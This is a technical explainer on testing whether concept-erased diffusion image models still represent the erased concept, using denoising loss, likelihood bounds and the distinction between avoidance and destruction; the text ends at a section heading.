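# Denoising loss and likelihood as tests of what an erased diffusion model still knows

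## Diffusion models, concept erasure and the question of what is left

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Text-to-image versions steer those steps towards a picture that fits a written prompt. Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator, or the way it samples, so that it stops producing a chosen concept. Most erasure research uses the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, because anyone can download its weights and edit them. Its developers trained it on an enormous number of captioned images from the web, and it learned to produce content that people later wanted removed, such as explicit images or the style of a particular living painter.

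An alternative to erasing a concept is to filter the training data and retrain the model, but this takes a lot of compute and has worked less well than hoped. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered out explicit images, at 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 prompts that tend to draw out inappropriate pictures, that model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from the older Stable Diffusion v1.4. The paper's own erasure edit to v1.4 reduced the 796 to 134, using only a short text description of the concept and 1,000 small training steps.

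Counts like these describe a model's outputs but not what remains inside it. Suppose someone erases "church" from v1.4, enters the prompt "a picture of a church" and gets a meadow. The edited model may no longer represent churches, or it may represent them much as the base model (the model before erasure) did but generate something else whenever the word appears in a prompt. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how the model works.

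### Adding noise and predicting it

Take a photograph of a church and call it $x_0$. The noising process mixes it with random numbers $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The index $t$ counts noise levels, usually from 1 to 1,000, and $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. The mix at each level can be calculated from the noise schedule in the usage example of the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* by CompVis, the research group behind the first release. At level 500, the photograph has a weight of about 0.53 and the noise about 0.85. At level 1,000, the photograph's weight is 0.07, too low for a person to see a church in the result.

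The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, takes the noisy image, the noise level and an encoding $c$ of the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make the following quantity small, on average over images, noise samples and levels:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

This is the denoising loss, the mean squared error between the noise that went into the image and the noise that the network predicts.

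Learning to predict noise teaches a network what churches look like because of the squared error in the loss. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the noise patterns that could have led to $x_t$, each weighted by how probable the underlying image is. This average hardly depends on prior expectations when the noise is light, because the building is still visible. When the noise is heavy, a dark vertical smear could be a steeple, a tree or a chimney, and a good estimate depends on how common each was in the training data. A network with no representation of steeples should therefore do worse on the smears that are steeples.

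There is a more exact way to put this. For an ideally trained network,

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) = -\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability density of images at noise level $t$. The noise prediction therefore points away from more probable images, and subtracting it moves the image towards them. The same link to probability is why a suitably weighted sum of denoising losses gives a floor under the model's log-likelihood of an image, the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

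Generation runs the process backwards. It begins with pure noise $x_T$, and at each step a sampler uses the network's prediction to form an estimate of the finished image, then goes back to a slightly lower noise level than before. In the sampler DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), the step is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z$$

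$$\text{with}\quad \hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

where $z$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it enters. Samplers typically skip most of the 1,000 levels and take about 50 steps. With $\sigma_t = 0$ nothing random happens after the start, so the starting noise and the prompt together fix the picture.

### How the word "church" gets in

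Stable Diffusion v1 passes the prompt to CLIP, a network that other researchers had already trained on images and text, and whose text encoder Stable Diffusion's developers left fixed. It turns the prompt into a series of vectors. These reach the denoising network through cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image features at each position, while the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text vectors. The length of a query or key vector is $d$. Each image patch therefore receives a weighted mixture of information from the words, and "church" can have a large weight in a patch that contains a steeple-like shape.

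Only part of a concept comes through this route. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar images of cars, generated from prompts with and without the word "car". Cross-attention's contribution to the car's features depended on whether the prompt included the word. The self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to each other, contributed in both cases. A network can therefore hold a good deal of information about churches in weights that do not process the prompt directly.

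Cross-attention alone gives rather loose obedience to the prompt, and in practice samplers strengthen it by classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes a conditional prediction, with the prompt, and an unconditional prediction, with the empty prompt. The sampler then uses

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + w\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\bigr]$$

The difference in brackets is the direction in which the word "church" shifts the prediction, and the guidance scale $w$, often 7.5, amplifies it. Guidance requires the network to predict without a prompt too, so the developers of v1.4 dropped the text from 10% of training examples, according to CompVis. Guidance also makes it easier for an edit to stop the prompt from producing churches. The edit can do so just by turning the bracketed difference away from them, even if it leaves the unconditional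 prediction unchanged.

### Working on a compressed image

Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that shrinks an image to a smaller array (the latent) and a decoder network that turns the latent back into an image. They then trained the diffusion model only on latents, so that it would not have to model the detail that nobody notices, which takes up most of the bits in a digital photograph.

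Stable Diffusion v1 encodes a 512 × 512 photograph with three colour channels (786,432 numbers) as a 4 × 64 × 64 latent (16,384 numbers). The formulas above stay the same, with the latent in place of the photograph. The denoising loss on a photograph of a church is therefore an error over the latent's 16,384 numbers rather than over pixels.

Erasure methods normally leave the autoencoder unchanged. The decoder can therefore still reconstruct a photograph of a church from its latent, so a successful reconstruction is no evidence about the erasure. Because the base and erased models share an encoder, a tester can also give both the same latent with the same added noise and attribute any difference in loss to the edit.

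### How the erasure methods work

The method of Gandikota and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), uses the base model as a teacher. They state the goal as a new distribution over images:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the base model's weights, $c$ for the concept and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. The more an image looks like a church to the base model, the more its probability should fall. Turned into noise predictions, this gives the target for fine-tuning:

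$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t) - \eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\bigr]$$

The prompt "church" must now produce the reverse of its original shift. ESD has two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights and suits concepts that a prompt names, such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other weights and suits content, such as nudity, that can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

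ESD was much less effective at erasing churches than other object classes on average. The ESD researchers made ten ESD-u models, each with one class erased, generated 500 images per class and had an image classifier label them. On average, the classifier found the erased class in 12.6% of images, down from 78.2% for the base model. For church, it was 54.2%, down from 73.8%. In some cases, the edit removed the crosses but left the building. Erasing church also reduced accuracy on the nine classes the model was supposed to keep, from 78.7% to 71.6%.

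Several other methods recur in this literature. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) computes new cross-attention weights directly from a formula, so that "church" produces something else while a list of other concepts is preserved. Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure (RECE) repeats this kind of edit, each time looking for text embeddings that still produce the concept and erasing those too.

Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its denoising loss on images of the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) uses 500 generated images per concept and limits training to 60 steps because longer runs damage the model in general. The task vector method first fine-tunes the network to produce more of the concept, such as churches, then moves the original weights in the direction opposite to that change. STEREO first searches for adversarial prompts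 that revive the concept, then fine-tunes the model using those prompts.

Safe Latent Diffusion, by contrast, adds a guidance term at sampling time that pushes away from the unwanted concept, and leaves all the weights unchanged. Anyone with the weights can omit the term. A test of the network alone would therefore be a test of the base model, including what it learned about churches.

### Avoidance and destruction

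Lu and colleagues propose two accounts of what erasure does to a concept, however the model is edited. They had already drawn the distinction in a workshop paper, *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?* In guidance-based avoidance, erasure interferes with the model's internal guidance and redirects generation to some other concept. In destruction-based removal, erasure lowers the unconditional likelihood of generating the concept, possibly to zero, but leaves the guidance itself intact.

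In the running example, avoidance means that the prompt "a picture of a church" now guides the sampler towards meadows, while church images remain as probable as before. Under destruction, the prompt still guides the sampler towards church images, but they have little probability left, so the sampler produces a similar image, perhaps of a barn.

The published definition of destruction refers to the "unconditional" likelihood of generating the concept, meaning the likelihood when the model is given no prompt. In a preprint of the paper, Lu and colleagues wrote only of reducing the likelihood of generating the concept. Any erasure that works makes a church less likely when the prompt asks for one, so under that wording avoidance would also count as destruction. The published definition still leaves destruction a matter of degree, since it covers both a model that has become half as likely to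 produce a church and a model that cannot produce one.

ESD shows how far a method's stated aim can lie from its mechanism. The goal is a statement about $P_\theta(x)$, the distribution without any prompt, and reads like destruction. The fine-tuning target, however, concerns only the conditional prediction. Suppose that fine-tuning meets the target exactly and leaves the unconditional prediction alone. Putting the target into the guidance formula gives

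$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t) - w\eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\bigr]$$

With $\eta = 1$, the prompt "church" pushes the sampler away from churches exactly as strongly as it used to push it towards them. The edited model must still represent churches to do this, because it has to reproduce the direction in order to reverse it. This is a pure case of avoidance, and Lu and colleagues classify both variants of ESD that way, along with most of the methods they tested.

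In practice, fine-tuning can also change the unconditional prediction. ESD-u alters weights that this prediction uses, and even ESD-x may disturb it slightly, because in Stable Diffusion the empty prompt passes through the same cross-attention layers as any other prompt. Each edited model therefore needs its own measurement of how much the unconditional prediction retains about churches.

We can't tell from the meadow whether the model has lost the concept of a church or is evading it. A diffusion model produces a coherent picture even when given a string of random letters, so a model to which "church" means nothing should produce a coherent but irrelevant picture too. That is why people tend to take a coherent picture without a church in it as proof of removal. But as Lu and colleagues point out, a model that evades the concept would produce the same kind of picture.

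*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the form of the erasure objective. It argues that most methods constrain what the model generates under a narrow set of prompts, which does not imply that the concept is gone everywhere else. This reasoning is hard to dispute, but it does not establish whether a particular model has retained the concept of a church. Small changes to prompts or weights can easily revive a concept, and the paper takes this as a sign that the underlying representation is intact. "Intact" seems too strong, because a damaged representation might be enough to bring back a recognisable church.

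### Showing the model a church

Much research responds by searching for prompts that still produce the erased concept, but a failed search proves little because another prompt may succeed. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) instead took an image of the concept and looked for starting noise from which the erased model would recreate it. For models edited with state-of-the-art methods, they found noise that was likely and also produced a high-quality image.

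A simpler version needs no sampling. The base model and the erased model each predict the noise added to encoded real photographs of churches that were not used in the erasure, once with the prompt "a picture of a church" and once with the empty prompt. If the edit only redirected the word, the erased model's loss should be higher than the base model's with the church prompt and close to it with the empty prompt. If the edit made churches themselves improbable, the erased model's loss should be higher with the empty prompt as well.

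## Deciding what the test is meant to show

A tester could write that the model "still knows" churches after measuring the loss with either the church prompt or the empty prompt, but the two losses are evidence about different claims. "Still knows" can mean at least four things, and one can be true of an edited model while another is false, so the tester has to choose a claim before choosing a score.

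### Four claims and their quantities

One claim is that the word still points to the images. For a photograph of a church $x$, the quantity is $\log p(x\mid\text{"church"})$, the log-likelihood with the prompt. A photograph can score well here simply because it is likely under any prompt, so the tester should also subtract its log-likelihood under the empty prompt, written $\varnothing$. If we treat the empty prompt as giving the model's overall distribution of images, Bayes' rule shows what the difference means:

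$$\log p(x\mid\text{"church"}) - \log p(x\mid\varnothing) = \log p(\text{"church"}\mid x) - \log p(\text{"church"})$$

The difference is positive if the word makes the photograph more likely, negative if the word makes it less likely, and zero if the word has no effect.

The model may also still assign the images high likelihood when the prompt doesn't name the concept. $\log p(x\mid\varnothing)$ alone measures this, and it matters whenever someone uses the model without naming the concept. *ACE* (2025) gives an example from image editing, in which a user supplies a picture of Pikachu with the instruction "Add sunglasses". An erasure that depends on the word "Pikachu" in the prompt has no effect here, so the model edits the picture as usual.

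A weaker claim is that some prompt still fits the images, whether or not it contains the word "church". Its quantity is the lowest denoising loss over prompts:

$$\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

Published prompt-search evaluations such as UnlearnDiffAtk, one of the tests that Lu and colleagues ran, use this objective. The empty prompt is one of the candidates, so the minimum can never be higher than the loss without a prompt, and it adds information only when it is clearly lower. Even then, the lower loss may come from information in the prompt rather than in the model. In Stable Diffusion v1, an encoded prompt has 77 vectors of 768 numbers, or 59,136 numbers in all, more than three times the size of the latent. A search that can adjust all of them could encode much of the photograph in the prompt, and it might do so equally well for a photograph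 of something the model never learned.

The last claim is that the model would still produce the concept. Its quantity is the concept probability, the total probability that a sample shows a church:

$$P(\text{church}\mid c) = \int_{S} p(x\mid c)\,dx$$

where $S$ is the set of all images that show one. This depends on the prompt and also on the sampler. Classifier-free guidance draws images from a different distribution than $p(x\mid c)$, so the likelihood of a photograph under the plain conditional prediction does not directly describe what users see at a guidance scale of 7.5.

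Concept probability and likelihood also differ in scale. If an edit makes every church image 100 times less likely, the model produces churches 100 times less often, but the log-likelihood of each church photograph falls by only 4.6, or about 0.0003 for each of the 16,384 numbers in the latent. A big change in what the model produces can therefore be a tiny change in an average score. Conversely, an edit might make the test photographs very unlikely but leave many other church images about as likely as before. For these reasons, estimates of concept probability need samples from the model.

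### What avoidance and destruction predict

The definitions by Lu and colleagues imply how each of the four quantities should change from the base model. The table lists these changes for an edit that has worked in the ordinary sense, meaning that the prompt "a picture of a church" no longer produces churches.

| Claim | Quantity | Avoidance | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word still points to the images | $\log p(x\mid\text{"church"})$ | Falls | Falls, but no further than the log-likelihood with the empty prompt |
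| The images are still likely without the word | $\log p(x\mid\varnothing)$ | Stays about the same | Falls a long way |
| Some prompt still fits the images | Lowest loss over prompts | Stays low, since the empty prompt still fits | Rises |
| The model would still produce the concept | Concept probability | Falls with the church prompt, stays about the same with the empty prompt | Falls with every prompt |

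The score with the church prompt falls in both columns, so the test depends on the score with the empty prompt, $\log p(x\mid\varnothing)$. For destruction to explain the missing churches, this score must fall far enough to outweigh the effect of the prompt. Suppose that the base model, with no prompt, produces churches and barns equally often, and that adding the word "church" raises the odds of a church over a barn to 1,000 to 1. Destruction does not change the effect of the word. An edit that makes churches half as likely therefore reduces the odds only to 500 to 1, and the prompt still produces churches. Barns become more likely than churches only once the edit makes churches more than 1,000 times less likely, a fall of 6.9 in log-likelihood.

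Guidance makes the required fall larger. Multiplying the word's effect by $w$ roughly raises the 1,000 to the power $w$, so at $w = 7.5$ the fall has to be about 52. (This is rough because guidance acts separately at each noise level, and the result is not exactly a sample from the reweighted distribution.) The odds in this example are invented, but a tester can estimate the real ones from the base model's scores. If the church prompt has stopped working and the unconditional log-likelihood has fallen by much less than the amount calculated this way, destruction can't be the whole explanation.

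Real models may not fit either column. Lu and colleagues write that the dichotomy is not absolute, and their results for STEREO illustrate this. After they searched for a text embedding that would revive the concept, a classifier found the concept in only 6.3% of images, which looks like destruction. When the edited model instead completed images that the base model had begun, taking over after 10 of the 50 steps, the classifier found the concept in 21.2%.

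### Scores that follow from how the method works

For some methods, we know part of the result before measuring anything. Safe Latent Diffusion does not change the model's weights, so every likelihood score must match the base model's, and any difference must come from a bug in the test.

The outputs can still change a great deal. In *Selective Amnesia*, Heng and Soh (2023) generated 1,000 images from prompts containing "Brad Pitt" and ran a celebrity detector on them. Where the detector found a face, the average probability that it was Pitt's was 0.606 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.005 with Safe Latent Diffusion. They suspect that distorted faces account for the low score. Even so, the concept probability under this sampler and these prompts evidently fell, although the network was unchanged.

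Methods that edit cross-attention are less simple, because the empty prompt passes through the edited weights too. For UCE we can work out what happens to it. According to *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), the method looks for a new key or value matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

The $c_i$ are text vectors for the concepts to erase, the $v_i^*$ are the outputs that should replace theirs, and the $c_j$ are text vectors for the concepts to preserve. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds on UCE, includes a further preservation term that guarantees a solution. Call the matrix from the preservation terms $A$. With a single erased concept $c$, the solution is

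$$W = W_{\text{old}} + (v^* - W_{\text{old}}c)\,c^{\top}(A + cc^{\top})^{-1}$$

Now apply the edited matrix to a text vector $c_\varnothing$ from the empty prompt:

$$Wc_\varnothing = W_{\text{old}}c_\varnothing + s\,(v^* - W_{\text{old}}c), \qquad s = c^{\top}(A + cc^{\top})^{-1}c_\varnothing$$

The bracket is the full change the edit is supposed to make to "church". The empty prompt receives $s$ times that change. Putting the empty prompt on the list of concepts to preserve makes $s$ small, but the objective does not force it to zero.

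ESD-x has no such formula because it trains the weights step by step, but *Set You Straight* (2025) notes the same kind of spillover in fine-tuning that does not constrain the unconditional output. A somewhat higher loss with the empty prompt may therefore be a side effect of avoidance. For the method in *ACE*, the higher loss is intended, because training gives the unconditional prediction its own erasure target so that the protection also covers edits like the sunglasses.

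The expected result also depends on what replaces the erased word. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that earlier methods commonly map the concept to something generic, such as a neutral concept or the empty prompt. Lu and colleagues ran UCE with the empty prompt as the replacement. If that edit succeeds completely, "church" has the same effect as no prompt, and the difference between the two log-likelihoods goes to zero. ESD reverses the word's effect, so the difference should become negative, and a classifier built from the model may do worse than chance on churches. Both results are forms of avoidance, and a tester who expects only one could misread the other.

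### Methods that train on the test's own score

Some erasure methods directly worsen the metric that the tester plans to report. Gradient ascent raises the denoising loss by design, and the version that Lu and colleagues used raises it on training images paired with their prompts. A high loss on church images with a church prompt therefore shows that the optimisation worked. It is weak evidence about what the model represents, because a network can always raise the loss further by predicting the noise worse.

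Bad predictions may also spread well beyond churches. When Lu and colleagues had a classifier check images of concepts they had not erased, it recognised 52.2% after gradient ascent and 75.0% after UCE. They count gradient ascent as destruction because of its results on tests the training had not targeted. For example, when they searched for a text embedding that would revive the erased concept, the classifier found the concept in 0.6% of images from the gradient ascent models and 71.2% from the UCE models.

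The overlap is even closer in Panda, Varun and colleagues (2025). *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* fine-tunes a model to increase a weighted denoising loss on the images to forget, with a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. Several of the paper's models generate digits or small photographs and take no prompt. For these models, the training target is essentially the unconditional score, which the table uses to separate avoidance from destruction. A tester who scored the same kind of image without a prompt would find "destruction" whatever else had happened inside the model.

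Panda and colleagues describe this part of the objective as reducing the log-likelihood of the images. But what they derive it from is a lower bound, and lowering a floor need not lower what stands above it. Heng and Soh had already raised this problem in 2023. For any image,

$$\log p(x) = \text{ELBO}(x) + \text{gap}(x), \qquad \text{gap}(x) \ge 0$$

so training can push the ELBO down by widening the gap while the likelihood barely moves. They showed a failure of this kind with a variational autoencoder, an older type of generative model that also trains on an ELBO. They trained it to lower the bound for the handwritten digit 0 and maintain it for the other digits. The model went on producing zeros, and its other digits got much worse. This was a small model of a different type, so it does not tell us how wide the gap becomes in an edited Stable Diffusion. It does show that an ELBO can be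 a poor training target for forgetting, and the same weakness applies when a tester reads a low ELBO as proof that the concept is gone.

Heng and Soh's own method, Selective Amnesia, avoids pushing the bound down. The user chooses replacement images for the erased prompt, and training makes those more likely. For Brad Pitt, the replacements were pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated from "a middle aged man". If $p$ is the original distribution of images for the prompt and $q$ the replacement distribution, they prove that

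$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[\log p(x\mid\theta^{q},c) - \log p(x\mid\theta^{*},c)\bigr] = -D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\theta^q$ are the weights before and after the change, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the two distributions differ more. The average log-likelihood of the original images therefore falls by exactly this divergence.

The proof assumes that the base model fits its data perfectly and that the new model fits the replacements perfectly. It also covers only the part of the objective that deals with the replacements. The actual training also penalizes changes to important weights and rehearses images of other concepts, and Heng and Soh needed these additions. Without rehearsal, in a test on small photographs, the Fréchet Inception Distance, an image-quality measure on which lower is better, rose from 9.08 to 126. The theorem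 is therefore a reason to expect a lower likelihood in practice, but it does not guarantee one.

Selective Amnesia is closer to avoidance than to destruction, even though its theory concerns likelihood. Training a model to generate ordinary middle-aged men for the prompt "Brad Pitt" redirects the name. The theorem concerns the likelihood of an image given the prompt, $\log p(x\mid c)$, so it does not cover pictures of Pitt under the empty prompt.

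Heng and Soh's experiment on nudity suggests how much this can matter. They trained the model on four prompts ("nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual") and changed only layers outside cross-attention, hoping for a broader effect. The edited model produced far less nudity than v1.4, but more than ESD or Safe Latent Diffusion. The prompts that still produced nude images generally named artistic styles or figures associated with nudity, without using an explicit term for it.

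For methods like these, a low loss on concept images would be strong evidence against the erasure, because it would mean that training had failed to meet its own objective. A high loss adds little evidence of erasure unless the tester also measures something the training did not optimise, such as the score with the empty prompt (if training always used captions) or the share of sampled images that show the concept. Testing on real photographs helps if training used generated images, but it only checks whether the effect carries over to new images.

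### What to fix before measuring

Scoring a few hundred photographs at many noise levels and with several prompts gives researchers many ways to find a pattern afterwards. Writing down the following points before running the test makes that harder. The examples assume a test of ESD-u on churches.

1. State the claim and its quantity, for instance that church images are as likely under the empty prompt as they were before the edit.
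2. Give the exact prompt, or the full set of prompts if the test searches for the best one. Note which of them the erasure method trained on.
3. Choose the images. Real photographs of churches that played no part in the erasure are the natural choice here, and their number and source belong in the plan.
4. Name the comparison. The base model should receive the same latents with the same noise, and photographs of other buildings can reveal whether the edit has made the model worse at everything.
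5. Decide which result would count against the claim. Here it could be a rise in the empty-prompt loss that is clearly larger for churches than for the other buildings, with "clearly" turned into a number before the first measurement.

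## Measuring denoising loss and the evidence lower bound on concept images

The planned test of ESD-u on churches needs two networks (v1.4 and the edited copy), two prompts ("a picture of a church" and the empty prompt) and two sets of photographs, one of churches and one of other buildings. Each photograph gets four losses, one for each combination of network and prompt.

1. Encode every photograph once and save the latent. The encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number in the latent, and using the mean avoids extra randomness. Stable Diffusion v1 also expects the latent multiplied by a fixed constant, 0.18215. Without it, both networks work on latents of the wrong scale and neither set of losses means much.
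2. Choose the noise levels, perhaps 40 of them, and use the same ones for every photograph. Space them as evenly in log signal-to-noise ratio (defined below) as the 1,000 available levels allow.
3. At each level, draw noise from a standard normal distribution with a saved random seed and mix it into the latent.
4. Give both networks the same noisy latent, with each prompt in turn and with guidance off. Record the squared error divided by 16,384, which is the loss per dimension.
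5. Average the repeated draws at each level and keep those averages. Only then average over the levels.
6. For each photograph and prompt, subtract the base model's loss from the edited model's.

Step 6 works because the two networks receive identical inputs. A photograph of a plain white chapel is easier to denoise than one of a Gothic façade, and some noise draws are harder than others, but most of this variation affects both networks equally, so the subtraction removes it.

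Using the same noise levels for every image matters just as much. *LoReUn* (2025) measured the loss at each level on images to be unlearned, before unlearning began, and the scale of the loss changed with the level. Ordinary training draws a random level for each image, so losses collected during training cannot be compared fairly between images. Scoring every image at every level takes a lot of computation, so *LoReUn* evaluates a sample of both. Scoring 400 photographs at 40 levels with two networks and two prompts requires 64,000 predictions, even with only one noise draw for each combination.

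### From denoising loss to a bound on likelihood

The signal-to-noise ratio at level $t$ is $\alpha_t/(1-\alpha_t)$, and $\lambda$ is its natural logarithm. In Stable Diffusion v1, $\lambda$ falls from about 7.1 at level 1, where the photograph is almost clean, to about −5.4 at level 1,000.

The standard bound on a diffusion model's log-likelihood has three parts, as *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) sets out:

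$$\log p_\theta(x_0) \ge -L_T - L_0 - \sum_{t>1} \mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,x_0)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\bigr)$$

The term $L_T$ compares the fully noised photograph with pure noise and does not involve the network. $L_0$ covers the last step, from almost clean to clean, and the sum covers the steps in between. In each term of the sum, $q$ is the distribution of the slightly cleaner latent given the original photograph, and $p_\theta$ is the network's estimate of that distribution.

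If both are normal distributions with the same variance, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance. This works out to

$$\tfrac12\,\bigl(e^{\lambda_{t-1}} - e^{\lambda_t}\bigr)\,\lVert x_0 - \hat{x}_0\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_0$ is the network's estimate of the finished latent. An error in the noise estimate becomes an error in the latent, with $\lVert x_0-\hat{x}_0\rVert^2 = e^{-\lambda_t}\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$. The exponentials cancel when the steps are small, and each term becomes half the step in $\lambda$ times the squared noise error. Adding up the steps gives

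$$\text{ELBO}(x_0\mid c) = C - \frac12\int_{\lambda_{\min}}^{\lambda_{\max}} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_\lambda,\lambda,c)\rVert^2\,d\lambda$$

with $L_T$ and $L_0$ inside $C$. Kingma and colleagues put the bound in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio in 2021, and Kingma and Gao took it further in 2023. $C$ drops out of a comparison between two models if $L_0$ is about the same in both. The change in the ELBO is then minus half the integral of the change in loss.

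Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, arrive at nearly the same expression from information theory. They use an identity by Kong and colleagues (2023), which takes this form after a change of variable to $\lambda$:

$$-\log p(x) = \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e) + \frac12\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon^*(x_\lambda,\lambda)\rVert^2 - \frac{d\,e^{\lambda}}{1+e^{\lambda}}\Bigr)\,d\lambda$$

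Here $d$ is the number of dimensions. The equality holds because $\epsilon^*$ is by definition the best noise predictor for the distribution $p$. A real network only approximates such a predictor, and an edited network may not be close to the best predictor for any distribution. For an edited model, the tester can therefore rely only on the inequality.

Some papers use "ELBO" for a quantity with different weights. Heng and Soh, for instance, use it for a plain sum of squared errors over the noise levels, which they describe as a reweighted bound. Two values in nats (units of natural logarithm) are comparable only if they use the same weighting.

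### What a single average hides

Training draws noise levels uniformly from 1 to 1,000, whereas the ELBO weights each level by how much $\lambda$ changes there. The noise schedule of Stable Diffusion v1 gives the following shares.

| Noise levels | Log signal-to-noise ratio | Share of the training average | Share of the ELBO integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 7.1 to 2.1 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 to 500 | 2.1 to −1.0 | 40% | 25% |
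| 500 to 1,000 | −1.0 to −5.4 | 50% | 35% |

The lightest tenth of the noise levels makes up two fifths of the ELBO, and errors are also largest there. If latents were independent standard normal numbers, the best possible loss per dimension at level $t$ would be $\alpha_t$, which is 0.90 at level 100, 0.28 at level 500 and 0.005 at level 1,000. Real latents have structure that a network can use, so real losses are lower, but they should also decrease as noise increases. This is because the network has to separate faint noise from fine texture at light levels, while at heavy levels nearly all of its input is noise, which is easy to predict.

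This weighting is poorly suited to testing for knowledge of churches. At noise level 50, the remaining error is in details like brickwork and foliage, which also appear in other photographs. Knowledge of churches matters mostly at the middle and heavy levels, where errors are small, so even a proportionally large change there can be hard to see in an average dominated by fine texture. An artist's brushwork may show up at lighter levels than a steeple does.

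The tester can solve this by plotting a profile of the change in loss against $\lambda$, with one curve for churches and one for the other buildings, and comparing the curves at each level. A gap that opens only at heavy noise would suggest that the edit made church-like compositions less expected. If both curves rise together at light noise, the edit has probably damaged texture rendering in general. The curves could also cross, with loss rising more for churches than for other buildings at heavy noise and less at light noise, and the average would then show no effect.

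The ELBO is still useful because, unlike the profile, it sums the losses across noise levels, using the only weights that give a bound on log-likelihood. The unweighted average is fine for detecting that something changed, but it does not give such a bound.

### Turning a difference in loss into nats

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that the losses with the empty prompt, averaged evenly over $\lambda$, come out as follows.

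| Photographs | Base model | Edited model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 0.1500 | 0.1530 | 0.0030 |
| Other buildings | 0.1480 | 0.1500 | 0.0020 |

Two thirds of the rise on churches also occurs on other buildings. The remaining third is 0.0010 per dimension, or a squared error of 16.4 over 16,384 dimensions. Multiplying that by half of an assumed 12 units of $\lambda$ gives a fall of about 98 nats. (The full range of v1 is closer to 12.4 units, which would give 102.) Without the comparison photographs, the tester would have reported a fall of 295 nats.

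This small difference in loss produces such a large number because a latent has many dimensions, which also means that small measurement errors matter. The right unit for calculating the standard error is the photograph, using its change in loss averaged over all noise levels and noise draws. Treating 40 noise levels of one photograph as 40 independent observations would make the result look far more certain than it is.

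Say there are 200 photographs in each set, and the change varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.0040 for churches and 0.0035 for other buildings. The standard error of the excess is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0040^2}{200} + \frac{0.0035^2}{200}} \approx 0.00038$$

or about 37 nats. The excess is then 98 nats with a 95% interval from roughly 26 to 171. Separate photographs for each model would have been much worse. If raw losses vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error on churches alone would be 0.0030, as large as the whole change.

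These figures also show what a test of this size can detect. In the earlier example of churches and barns, destruction required a fall of 6.9 nats without guidance and about 52 with it. The tester would need about 400 photographs in each set to make two standard errors equal 52 nats, and about 23,000 to make them equal 6.9. A few hundred photographs can therefore reveal a large loss of density, but a result of "no significant change" doesn't rule out a fall that would matter without guidance. A fall of 98 nats on these photographs also doesn't mean that the model produces churches $e^{98}$ times less often, since the probability may have moved to slightly different churches.

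### Why a poor score proves less than a good one

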